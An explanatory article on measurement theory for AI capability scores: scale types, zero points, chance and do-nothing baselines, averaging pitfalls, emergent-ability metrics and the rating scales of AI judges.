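# Zero points and reference baselines in the measurement of AI capability

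## What a zero and a baseline mean in measurement

A capability score is a number for how well an AI system performs on some set of tasks. Companies, government institutes and independent researchers produce these scores mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let people compare systems. Nobody can observe capability directly, so the score serves as evidence of what a system is able to do. The conclusions a reader can draw from a score depend on where its zero lies and on the reference baseline, which is the system, person, group or condition used for comparison. Many of the concepts involved are older than AI and took shape in a long argument among physicists and psychologists over whether sensations such as loudness could be measured in the way length is.

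If model A scores 30% on a benchmark and model B scores 60%, B answered twice as many questions correctly. We can conclude from these scores that B is also twice as capable only if three conditions hold. First, a higher score must mean more capability. Second, equal gaps in score must match equal gaps in capability, so that the step from 0% to 30% is as large as the step from 30% to 60%. Third, a score of 0% must mean no capability at all, because "twice" compares two distances from zero.

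### Four types of scale

A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated the measurement of sensation for seven years without reaching agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, traced the disagreement to the word "measurement", which covered several different activities. He proposed classifying scales by their permissible transformations, which are the changes one can make to a scale's numbers without losing information.

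On a nominal scale the numbers are only names, like those on football shirts, and replacing them one-to-one with other numbers loses nothing. On an ordinal scale the numbers show only order. The standard example is the Mohs scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which of them scratches which. Any change that keeps the order is permissible, so the hardnesses 1, 2 and 3 could just as well be 1, 50 and 51. The even spacing of the Mohs numbers is misleading, because other methods of measuring hardness put a wider gap between 9 and 10 than between 1 and 9, as Reese (1943) reports in *Norman Campbell's Theory of Fundamental Measurement*.

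An interval scale also fixes the relative size of differences. Its permissible transformations have the form ax + b, with a above 0, where multiplying by a changes the unit and adding b moves the zero. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, uses a = 9/5 and b = 32. A ratio scale permits only multiplication, ax with a above 0, as in converting metres to feet. This keeps the zero fixed and so preserves ratios. Stevens offers a check for doubtful cases. If a scale remains just as useful after adding a constant to its values, it is not a ratio scale. If it remains just as useful after squaring or cubing them, it is not an interval scale either.

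Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, matches each type with an example from AI. They fill the last column here.

| Scale type | Permissible transformation | Strongest claim it supports | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | same or different | a model's architecture |
| Ordinal | any order-preserving change | better or worse | rank on a leaderboard |
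| Interval | ax + b, with a above 0 | a bigger or smaller step | a hypothetical capability score from item response theory |
| Ratio | ax, with a above 0 | twice as much | training time, energy use, number of parameters |

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate ability and task difficulty together from patterns of success. Perrier calls the interval example hypothetical, and whether test scores ever reach an interval scale is disputed. Every entry in the bottom row is a resource that goes into a system or a measure of the system's size, not something the system can do.

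### Why 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C

Temperature shows what goes wrong when a ratio claim rests on an interval scale. The Celsius temperatures 20 and 10 have a ratio of 2, but in Fahrenheit they are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. In kelvins, whose zero is the lowest temperature that physics allows, they are 293 and 283, so the higher one is about 3.5% hotter. The ratios differ because each scale puts zero at a different temperature. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* notes that the Celsius zero does not correspond to an absence of temperature.

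Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, give a general test for whether a numerical claim is meaningful on a scale. The claim is meaningful if it stays true, or stays false, under every permissible transformation of the numbers in it. One of their examples is the claim that today's highest temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's. This is true in Fahrenheit if the readings are 110 and 100, but in Celsius the same readings are 43.3 and 37.8, with a ratio of 1.15, so the claim is false. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same on both scales. If the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

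Naming the scale rescues the failed claim, because "the Fahrenheit reading is 1.10 times yesterday's" is either true or false. But that sentence is partly about the Fahrenheit scale. Suppes and Zinnes point out that if the choice of Fahrenheit were more than a convention, some experiment on the weather could distinguish it from Celsius, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd.

We can apply the same test to the two models from the beginning. B's score of 60% is twice A's 30%. A makes 70 errors per hundred questions and B makes 40, a ratio of 1.75. The odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, are 3 to 7 for A and 3 to 2 for B, so B's are 3.5 times A's. B is ahead on all three measures, but the results alone give no reason to prefer one as the measure of capability. They therefore support calling B better than A, but not twice as capable.

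If scores reliably show only the order of the models, they also don't support claims about the size of the steps between them. Suppose models A, B and C score 30%, 60% and 80%. In percentage points, the step from A to B (30) is larger than the step from B to C (20). In odds, the models score about 0.43, 1.5 and 4, so the step from B to C is more than twice as large as the step from A to B. Anyone who claims that progress sped up or slowed down between these models has to give a reason for choosing one scale over the other.

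*Measurement Theory*, a note that favours the approach to test scores founded by the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, dissents on temperature. It holds that Celsius and Kelvin are both ratio scales, with zeros that come from different theories of heat. This view has some merit, since 20 °C is twice as far above the freezing point of water as 10 °C, and that remains true in Fahrenheit, where the distances are 36 and 18 degrees. But the doubling is in the distance from a chosen point, and the claim is clear only if it names that point. Freezing water serves here as an anchor, a system or point whose value people fix by decision so that they can state other values. Similarly, if AI scores are on an interval scale, one can say that B stands twice as far above a stated baseline as A does. Leaving out the baseline makes this a different claim, which is usually unsupported.

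### Where a scale gets its type

Stevens's types describe what one may do with an existing scale, but not what justifies assigning numbers to a property in the first place. The most influential answer is the representational theory of measurement, which David Krantz, Duncan Luce, Patrick Suppes and Amos Tversky developed in *Foundations of Measurement* (three volumes, the first published in 1971). In this theory, one starts with objects and the observable relations between them, and looks for an assignment of numbers that mirrors those relations. One must then prove that such an assignment exists, and prove which transformations of the numbers would still mirror the relations. These are the scale's permissible transformations.

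We can compare the lengths of two rods by placing them side by side, and we can join them end to end to form a new rod, whose length should be the sum of the two. If the first rod is longer than the second and the second is longer than the third, the first should be longer than the third. The order in which rods are joined should make no difference to the total length. If rods obey a few simple rules such as these, we can assign them numbers that reproduce both the ordering and the adding, and the only choice left is the unit. Length is therefore a ratio scale, and its zero is fixed by how rods can be compared and joined.

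Luce and Suppes (1974), in *Theory of Measurement*, list intelligence, along with loudness and hunger, among the attributes for which nobody had found a suitable way to combine two instances into a larger one. AI capability presents the same problem, since two copies of a model running side by side are not, in any agreed sense, a system with double the capability. Luce and Suppes describe an alternative called conjoint measurement, which observes how two factors jointly affect a result and works out how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. In its simplest form, where the effects add, this produces interval scales, on which the steps are comparable but the zero is still a convention.

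Perrier applies the theory to AI by asking whether numbers can represent the relation "is at least as capable as" among a set of systems. Even an ordinal scale requires this relation to be consistent, and Perrier notes that it may not be when systems are strong on different tasks. Suppose three models, X, Y and Z, take three tests. Ranked from best to worst, they finish X, Y, Z on the first test, Y, Z, X on the second, and Z, X, Y on the third. If "more capable" means winning on most tests, X is more capable than Y, Y than Z, and Z than X, so no assignment of numbers can represent the relation. An average over the tests would still produce a ranking, but only because whoever computes it has decided how much each test counts.

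Capability need not stay ordinal, because the type of a scale depends on the measurement procedure as well as the property. Hardness is ordinal when measured by scratching, but the Brinell, Vickers and Knoop methods allow ratio scales, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. A better procedure might do something similar for AI capability. Some statisticians also reject Stevens's types as rules for data analysis. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using them to guide the design of statistical software. That dispute is about which calculations an analyst may run, so it does not remove the problem with "twice as capable", which comes from the missing zero.

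### Three different zeros

"Zero" on an AI test may mean no correct answers, performance no better than guessing, or no ability.

A count of correct answers has a true zero, so on a fixed set of questions 60 correct answers is twice 30. But the same number belongs to a different type of scale when someone reads it as a measure of ability. *S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces a 1959 classification in which Stevens lists counts among the ratio scales and raw test scores among the ordinal ones.

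A system that guesses will usually get some answers right. If each question offers four possible answers and one is correct, random guessing scores 25% on average, and this expected score is the test's chance level. Suppose system A scores 30% on such a test and system B scores 60%. B's score is twice A's, but B's lead over the chance level is 35 points and A's is 5, so B's lead is seven times as large. On a test where the system must write out its own answer, guessing gets almost nothing right, so the chance level is close to zero. Evaluators can correct scores for guessing, but the corrected scores still measure a system by comparison with a guesser.

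A score of zero on a test does not imply a complete lack of ability. A child who can add and subtract has some mathematical ability but may get nothing right in a calculus examination. A test's zero point depends on how hard its easiest questions are, so changing the questions can change the ratio between two models' scores even if the models stay the same. Suppose models A and B correctly answer 30 and 60 questions on a 100-question benchmark. If 100 easy questions are added and both models answer all of them correctly, A scores 65% and B 80%, and the ratio of B's score to A's falls from 2 to about 1.23. If the added questions are instead so hard that neither model can answer any, the scores are 15% and 30%, and the ratio remains 2.

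Psychologists have mostly managed without this last zero. Stevens thought they seldom needed it because the amount of a human attribute is usually large compared with the differences between people, much as everyday temperatures are far above absolute zero. He saw no need to define zero intelligence. His reasoning applies less well to AI, because a comparison may include both very weak and very strong systems, and people want to say how many times better the strong ones are.

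### Comparison with a group or with a task

When a scale has no natural zero, one way to give its numbers meaning is to compare each test-taker with others, which makes the scores norm-referenced. For IQ, test makers give the test to a large sample of people, set the average at 100 and, on most modern tests, let 15 points equal one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. An IQ of 130 is thus two standard deviations above the average. An IQ of 0 would be more than six and a half standard deviations below it, not an absence of intelligence. For the same reason, an IQ of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of an IQ of 70. In *Representational Measurement Theory*, Luce and Suppes exclude ability testing from their subject because, as they describe it, it consists of counting correct answers and fitting the counts to a normal distribution for some group, with no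 axioms to show what the numbers represent.

A driving test is criterion-referenced, which means that its result is based on what the test-taker can do. The examiner checks the candidate against a list of required skills and faults to avoid, and the result does not depend on how well the other candidates drive that day.

AI scores can be norm-referenced or criterion-referenced. A leaderboard rank is norm-referenced, so a model can drop from third to fifth because two better ones have appeared, even though its own abilities have not changed. Some indices of AI capability resemble IQ in this respect, but use a few chosen models as the reference instead of a sample of people. A statement that a system can repair a particular kind of software fault under given conditions is criterion-referenced. A score of 60% on its own is often not quite either, although it looks criterion-referenced. It gives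 the share of a set of questions that the system answered correctly, but a reader who does not know the questions cannot tell what the system can do or whether 60% is high.

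## Deciding which claims a score must support

Before building a scale, an evaluator should write down the claim the scores must support, then look for the weakest scale that supports it, because each stronger scale adds an assumption that somebody has to defend. A regulator who wants extra safeguards for every model stronger than a named one needs only the order of the models. A forecaster who asks whether progress is speeding up has to compare the sizes of improvements. A company that advertises its new model as twice as capable as the old one needs a scale with a true zero.

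| Claim | What the numbers must carry | Weakest scale that will do |
|---|---|---|
| "A beats B" | order | ordinal |
| "A performs at the level of the median professional" | order, with people placed on the same scale | ordinal |
| "A is better than B on average over several tests" | comparable differences, unless A leads throughout | interval |
| "Progress sped up this year" | comparable differences | interval |
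| "B is twice as far above the baseline as A" | comparable differences and a named baseline | interval |
| "B is twice as capable as A" | comparable differences and a true zero | ratio |
| "B answered twice as many of these questions as A" | a count | ratio, but of answers |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, since a percentage is a ratio scale of correct answers but not of ability.

### Levels that claim only order

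Some schemes for describing AI progress use only the top rows of this table. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) propose one in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. They describe artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and they classify systems by performance and by generality, meaning the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given performance. An "Emerging" system equals or slightly exceeds an unskilled human. "Competent" begins at the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system earns a level by reaching it on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 they judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging at most other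 things, and so Emerging overall.

The levels are numbered from 0 to 5, but nothing in the scheme makes the steps equal. The step from Competent to Expert is 40 percentile points, while the step from Expert to Virtuoso is only 9. But the second step is larger when measured by the share of people who still do better. That share falls by a factor of 5 in the first step, from one in two to one in ten, and by a factor of 10 in the second, from one in ten to one in a hundred. The scheme also doesn't rank every pair of systems. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) cites AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a narrow Virtuoso system, but the scheme doesn't determine whether AlphaGo ranks above or below an Emerging general system.

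A scheme that claims only to rank systems can still be hard to apply. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate and say that unambiguous ones would require a standard benchmark of tasks, since the meaning of "most tasks" depends on which tasks are included. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses several definitions of AGI, finds that the step from human percentiles to levels needs to be specified further.

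The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a related scheme in 2025 with nine indicators, among them language, creativity and manipulation of objects, each with five levels. According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the levels rise in difficulty and differ qualitatively from one another. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, and a system at level 5 can simulate every aspect of the corresponding human ability. Many of the levels have no formal tests, so experts use their own judgement for those. In ratings finalised in November 2024, the OECD placed the AI systems of the time between levels 2 and 3 across the indicators.

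Level 4 on one of the OECD's nine AI capability scales is not twice level 2, and averaging a system's level 3 in language and level 2 in manipulation to get 2.5 gives no useful result. The OECD's suggested benchmark for human-level general intelligence, level 5 on all nine scales, avoids both problems because one can check each scale separately.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) produces a single "AGI Score" from 0% to 100%, where 100% stands for AGI. It divides cognition into ten components and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scores 27% and GPT-5 scores 57%, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) cites these figures as evidence of rapid improvement. They would support the claim that GPT-5 is about twice as far along as GPT-4, and past the halfway mark, only if a point gained in long-term memory equalled a point gained in mathematics and the last ten points equalled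 the first ten. The equal weights reflect a decision to favour breadth, not a finding that the steps are the same size.

### Two links between a score and what people care about

Inferring capability from a benchmark score takes two steps, and either can be weak. The first is from the score to the skill that the test measures, such as fixing bugs in well-documented open-source programs. The second is from that skill to what people care about, such as being a good software engineer.

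A score can support a claim about order even if it is only loosely related to the quality of interest. Consider a typing test for office assistants. If typing speed tends to go along with being good at the job at all, someone who types 80 words a minute is probably a somewhat better assistant than someone who types 40, other things being equal. A looser connection makes the evidence weaker but still favors the faster typist. The scores don't show that the faster typist is twice as good an assistant, even though 80 is twice 40 and words per minute form a ratio scale, because an assistant's value would also have to be proportional to typing speed. A claim about differences is only a little less demanding, since each extra ten words a minute would have to add the same amount of value whether the typist starts from 20 or from 100.

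If we don't know how usefulness depends on the skill a benchmark tests, scores may rank models by usefulness without showing how large the differences are. Suppose three models have 1, 2 and 3 units of the skill. If usefulness in real work grows with the square of the skill, their usefulness is 1, 4 and 9, and the second step is larger than the first. If it grows with the square root, the values are about 1, 1.41 and 1.73, and the second step is smaller, though the order is the same. We cannot learn which case holds from a benchmark alone, even one that measures the skill more accurately.

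Inferring ability from a score depends on a choice of theory. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, point out that an evaluator who reports average accuracy has in effect adopted classical test theory, in which a score equals a true score plus random error and every question is equally informative. Under item response theory, two models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates, because some questions separate strong systems from weak ones better than others, and the models may have missed different questions. Both theories treat errors as random. Jo and Wilson argue that this assumption suits people better than AI systems, whose answers can shift systematically with a question's wording, formatting or context. These shifts may not cancel out if a benchmark words each question only one way.

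### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

A dispute about "emergent abilities" concerned the size of steps in a score. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used this term for abilities that seemed to be missing from smaller language models and present in larger ones. On a graph of score against model size, the line stayed near the bottom over a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. If capability itself rose that way, nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do.

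Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. If a task calls for an answer of ten symbols, each with the same independent chance p of being right, a rule that credits only perfect answers gives an expected score of p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 100% in steps of ten points, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7%, 34.9% and 100%. On a graph, the score stays near zero and then climbs steeply, even though p rises at a constant rate. When Schaeffer and his colleagues rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how far each was from the correct one, the improvement looked smooth. They also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by choosing similarly harsh metrics.

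The argument shows that a jump in score need not mean a jump in capability, but it doesn't show that capability grows smoothly. The per-symbol score is also only one metric, and for some purposes all-or-nothing scoring is the right choice, since a password with one wrong character doesn't work. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues plotted performance against a model's error in predicting text instead of its size. On some tasks, models stayed at the level of guessing until that error fell below a threshold, even when performance was measured with continuous metrics. Schaeffer and a different group of co-authors found in 2024 that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because they also depend on the probability a model gives to each wrong option, which is harder to predict from scale.

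### When the average picks the winner

Averages raise the same difficulty, but it is harder to see. Model A scores 50% on one test and 90% on another, while model B scores 72% on both. B leads because its mean is 72%, compared with 70% for A.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On this scale, A scores 0 and 2.20, for a mean of 1.10, and B scores 0.94 on both tests. A now leads, although the models are the same and log-odds keep the order of the scores on each test. Converted back into percentages, the means are 75% for A and 72% for B.

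Averaging percentages and averaging log-odds can rank the same two models differently. If model A scores 50% and 90% on two tests and model B scores 72% on both, A has the higher average exactly when the step from 72 to 90 is larger than the step from 50 to 72. That step is smaller in percentage points (18 against 22), which puts B ahead, but larger in log-odds (1.25 against 0.94), which puts A ahead. An average therefore depends on a judgement about the size of differences, even if the person computing it doesn't notice. The mean percentage is enough to show that B would answer more questions on a pair of equally long tests. To claim that B is more capable, an evaluator also has to explain why percentage points are the right unit.

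Some comparisons of averages hold on any scale that preserves the order of the scores. *On Measurement Scales* (Larroulet Philippi, 2021) gives the condition, which statisticians call first-order stochastic dominance. For two models with the same number of scores, we can check it by listing each model's scores from worst to best. If one model is never behind at any position and is ahead in at least one, it has the higher average under every order-preserving change of the numbers. A model with 55% and 95% passes this check against A's 50% and 90%. B fails it because it is ahead of A at the bottom of the list and behind at the top. The check assumes that the same change applies to all the scores. When each test may have its own unknown spacing, a model must score at least as high as the other on every test.

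Researchers in information retrieval, which studies search engines, have argued over this in detail. One standard measure, reciprocal rank, scores a search 1 if the first useful result is at the top of the page, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on. The scores are usually averaged over many searches. Suppose one engine puts the first useful result in positions 1 and 4 on two searches, and another puts it in position 2 both times. The first engine has the better average reciprocal rank, 0.625 against 0.5, but the second has the better average position, 2 against 2.5, if positions are treated as evenly spaced.

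Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) argue in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that a mean requires an interval scale and that reciprocal rank is not one, because its possible values are unevenly spaced. They rely on the invariance test that Suppes and Zinnes used for temperature. In one example, five readings from Paris have a mean of 10.4 °C and five from Rome have a mean of 11.2 °C, and Rome's mean is also higher in Fahrenheit. The geometric mean, which multiplies the readings instead of adding them, is higher for Paris in Celsius but higher for Rome in Fahrenheit, so it supports no conclusion about which city is warmer. For search measures that fall short of an interval scale, they propose "intervalization", which involves listing all possible result pages, sorting them by the measure, and using each page's place in the sorted list as its new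 score.

The computer scientist Alistair Moffat disagrees. In his view, a measure is an interval scale if its numbers match how useful each page is to an identified group of users, even if the available values are unevenly spaced. He concludes that critics of reciprocal rank should bring evidence about users, and that replacing its values with evenly spaced ones distorts whatever they had captured. He also cites the remark that numbers don't remember where they came from, which appears in the statistician Frederic Lord's parable about a statistician who averages the numbers on football players' shirts. Ferrante and colleagues reply that even spacing is among the axioms from which theorists derive interval scales, and that a good reason for assigning certain numbers doesn't give those numbers the properties of a scale. They also cite an analysis of Lord's parable showing that the averages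 gave information about the machine that had issued the numbers, not about the players.

Moffat seems right about the spacing of the available values. A thermometer with marks only at 0, 10 and 40 °C still measures on an interval scale if the marks are in the right places. Intervalization also assumes that each move down the sorted list is an equal loss to the user. But Ferrante and colleagues are right that a plausible story about users is not enough. Averaging reciprocal ranks assumes that falling from first place to second makes a user worse off by three times as much as falling from second to third, and someone would have to check that quantitative claim.

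### How much anyone knows about the spacing

The psychologist Joel Michell has raised a more basic objection to measuring mental abilities in general. Whether an attribute has a quantitative structure, so that its differences stand in definite ratios to one another, is an empirical question. Michell calls answering it the scientific task and constructing a measuring procedure the instrumental task. He accuses psychometricians of going straight to the instrumental task by choosing a statistical model in which ability is a number on a continuous line, fitting it to test results, and reading off the quantities, without having tested whether ability is quantitative. Conjoint measurement, which examines how a change in one factor can offset a change in another, offers a possible test, but few psychologists have used it.

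Michell's objection also applies to AI, where evaluators borrow the same models. If a capability index has equal intervals because its formula assumes them, those intervals are not evidence that progress was steady. A well-fitting model is weak evidence that capability has a quantitative structure when a model with different spacing would fit about as well, though the objection does not rule out such a structure.

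Taken strictly, this would leave most AI scores on ordinal scales and forbid averaging them. Larroulet Philippi thinks that conclusion is too harsh. Nobody can fully verify the axioms of an interval scale, since they cover cases that no one has observed, so he asks what researchers know about the spacing. Suppose one group of minerals has a higher average hardness than another on a given scale. If the steps are equal, the first group is harder on average. If the steps are somewhat unequal, the higher average is still evidence of this, though less reliable. It would be worthless only if the steps were so uneven that the computed averages were unrelated to the real ones, and a researcher would need strong grounds to be certain of that. He argues that the usual ban on averaging ordinal scores makes sense only for someone with that certainty.

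On this account, "ordinal" and "interval" are the two ends of a continuum, and most real scales, even the Mohs scale, lie somewhere between them. Friedrich Mohs believed that the steps of his scale, apart from the last, were not very different in size, and later measurements largely confirmed this.

Model B's lead over model A on the mean holds unless a point between 72% and 90% is worth more than about 1.22 times (22/18) as much as a point between 50% and 72%. An evaluator with good reason to put that ratio below 1.2 could say that B is better on average without knowing the exact spacing. If the ratio might be 2, the average doesn't show which model is better. This argument requires some evidence about the spacing, which a leaderboard that publishes only percentages doesn't provide.

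### Testing the rating steps of AI judges

Researchers have begun to collect such evidence in one area, the use of language models to rate answers. Many tasks, such as writing a summary, have no answer key, so evaluators often ask a language model to rate each answer, for example from 1 to 5. Averaging these ratings treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, warn that this can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, and that collecting more ratings does not help.

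They and others use Rasch models, a branch of item response theory, which do not take the spacing for granted. In the version for ratings, the log-odds of giving rating k instead of the next lower one are

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where θ is the quality of the thing rated, δ the difficulty of the question asked about it, α the severity of the judge, and τₖ the threshold for moving up to rating k. With difficulty and severity at zero, the threshold is the point on the quality scale at which the two neighbouring ratings are equally likely. If the thresholds are evenly spaced, all the ratings between the lowest and the highest cover equal stretches of quality.

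The range that each rating covers can vary within one questionnaire. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development* (2026) gives thresholds from human respondents for two sets of questions with four possible ratings. For the questions about PCs, the thresholds are −3.59, 0.04 and 3.55, so the two middle ratings cover nearly equal ranges (3.63 and 3.51). For the questions about mobile devices, they are −2.25, −0.72 and 2.97, so one middle rating covers more than twice the range of the other (3.69 and 1.53).

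In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, rate 5,990 social media comments on ten questions about how hateful each comment was. They checked whether each threshold was higher than the one before, which is a weaker condition than even spacing. When this condition fails, some middle rating is not the most likely choice at any point on the scale. The thresholds rose in order for the questions on sentiment, respect, humiliation and attack. One step was out of order for insult and for status, and the thresholds for dehumanisation, violence and genocide showed no overall order. Human raters had also had trouble with the genocide question, which led the questionnaire's creators to cut it from five answers to two, so the fault does not lie only with the models.

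Raters can agree well on a question even when its thresholds are out of order, as the nine models did on the violence question (0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Sachdeva and Boudol also built one scale from the models' ratings and another from human ratings. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but the most severe questions were much further apart on the models' scale. The Rasch model's unit is open to Michell's objection, because the model's logistic curve fixes what counts as an equal step. However, thresholds in the wrong order are a warning sign even for someone who doubts the unit.

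Judges may also use different parts of the range. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that on a five-point scale one model may use all five ratings while another effectively uses only three. If the second model uses only 3, 4 and 5, the midpoint of its range is 4, so it gives a middling answer the same score that the first model gives a good one.

Even the order in which scores rank things is not always reliable. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared 17 freely downloadable models with human raters on 1,600 news summaries. The rank correlation between their estimates of quality was 0.37. It rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the seven larger models and the three expert humans, so the ranking of the summaries depended much on who was judging. Katoch and colleagues reanalysed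 MT-Bench, a benchmark on which GPT-4 judges other models' replies. They estimated that GPT-4's bias towards models from its own developer multiplied those models' odds of winning by about 1.5, though they give no margin of error. When they corrected for this bias and for the effects of a reply's length and position, the new ranking had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.80 with the uncorrected one. If there are no ties, this means the two rankings order about one pair of models in ten differently.

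## Finding the score of a system with no ability

The floor of a test is the score that a system without the tested ability would get, and it is often well above 0%. To find it, an evaluator calculates what random guessing would score and then tests a few systems that plainly lack the ability. The highest of these scores is the floor, and the evaluator can report other results as differences from it.

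### Chance level, for one try and for many

A random guess at a question with m options and one right answer is correct with probability 1/m. The chance level of a test is the average of these probabilities over its questions, so a test with equal numbers of two-option and four-option questions has a chance level of 37.5%. The chance level is 25% for MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark with four options per question, and about 10% for its successor MMLU-Pro, which offers up to ten. It is 0.1% for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

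A guesser's score can fall above or below the average by chance. On 100 four-option questions, the standard deviation of a guesser's score is 4.3 percentage points, and about one guesser in seven gets 30% or more. On 1,000 such questions, the standard deviation is 1.4 points, and fewer than one guesser in a thousand reaches 30%. A score of 30% is therefore stronger evidence of ability on the longer test.

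Luck counts for more when evaluators try several prompts and report the best result. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best of t prompts should face the best of t random guessers. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right. The probability that t independent guessers all get at most k right is F(k) multiplied by itself t times, so the best of them gets exactly k right with probability

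F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ

Multiplying each k by this probability, adding the results and dividing by n gives the expected best score. For ten tries at 100 four-option questions, it is about 32%, compared with 25% for a single try. For ten tries at 100 two-option questions, it is 57.5%. With 1,000 two-option questions, it would take more than 10,000 tries to reach the same expected best score.

Yauney and Mimno tested six small language models on 16 tasks, using up to 200 prompts that differed in their worked examples. In 255 of 288 experiments, the best prompt beat the ordinary chance level. In 56 of those 255 (22%), it did no better than the expected best score among as many random guessers as there were prompts. This higher baseline applies only to the questions used to choose the prompt. If the evaluator then runs the chosen prompt once on new questions, the ordinary chance level is the right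 comparison. The higher baseline may also be somewhat strict, because two prompts to the same model often produce the same answers and so amount to fewer than two independent tries.

### Systems that ignore the task

Some systems with no ability do better than random guessing. If 70% of the answers on a yes/no test are "no", a program that always answers "no" scores 70%, although the chance level is 50%. Multiple-choice options can also contain clues to the answer, for example when the right option tends to be the longest and most carefully worded. An evaluator can check for this by testing a model on the options without the question. The evaluator has to repeat this baseline for each model, since a stronger one may pick up more clues or even infer the missing question. For tests with written answers, the simplest baseline is an empty reply. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks with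 software tools, it is an agent that does nothing.

An agent that does nothing can score well above zero on some benchmarks. In τ-bench, an agent plays a customer-service representative who talks to a simulated customer and can change a database of bookings or orders. Some requests are impossible under the company's rules, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the grader passes the agent on these tasks if the database stays unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent returning empty responses passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent based on GPT-4o had scored 35%. They found a similar fault in WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, where the grader accepted an empty reply to questions whose correct answer was "N/A".

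An agent can also pass by printing too much. On 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 3.6% of its retail tasks, the grader searched the reply for a piece of text from the database, so an agent that printed the whole database would pass.

Several groups have since repaired the airline tasks, but most of the faults they describe are of other kinds. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) released τ-Bench Verified, which corrects wrong answer keys and unclear instructions. One correction favours inaction. The old key required the agent to send a customer a $150 certificate in breach of the airline's rules, but the new one requires it only to look up the customer's details. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 tasks as faulty, and HAL also offers a version with only the other 26. Barres, a developer of the successor τ²-bench, says τ³-Bench, which includes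 task fixes from users, was released in March 2026.

None of this guarantees a floor of zero, so anyone quoting an airline score should run the do-nothing agent on the same version of the test. Evaluators can build this check in from the start. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) developed software that writes grading programs. If a trial run shows that a program accepts a result known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state, the software rewrites the program once. When they compared the finished programs with τ²-bench's own grader, they included empty runs among the attempts they graded.

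### A baseline with everything except a language model

For some tasks, guessing and doing nothing are so easy to beat that a simple statistical method is a better baseline. One such task is answering questionnaires in place of people, which researchers increasingly use language models to do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models against the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about their work. Each model received the profiles of 100 of these employees, with details such as age, role and type of employer, and answered as each person in turn. The score, from 0 to 1, combines several measures of how closely the models' answers match patterns in the human data, including how often each answer occurs, how answers to different questions correlate, and how groups of employees differ.

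| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The middle option every time | 0.10 |
| Each answer drawn independently, at the frequencies seen in the human data | 0.44 |
| The best of 37 language models | 0.81 |
| A statistical model fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
| The real answers of the same 100 employees | 0.89 |

The statistical model in the fourth row is a Gaussian copula, which reproduces how often people choose each answer and how their answers to different questions are correlated. It has no access to the meaning of the questions. The best language model only matched it, despite the advantage of being selected from 37. Compared with the first row alone, 0.81 would have looked like strong evidence that the language model understood the people it was imitating.

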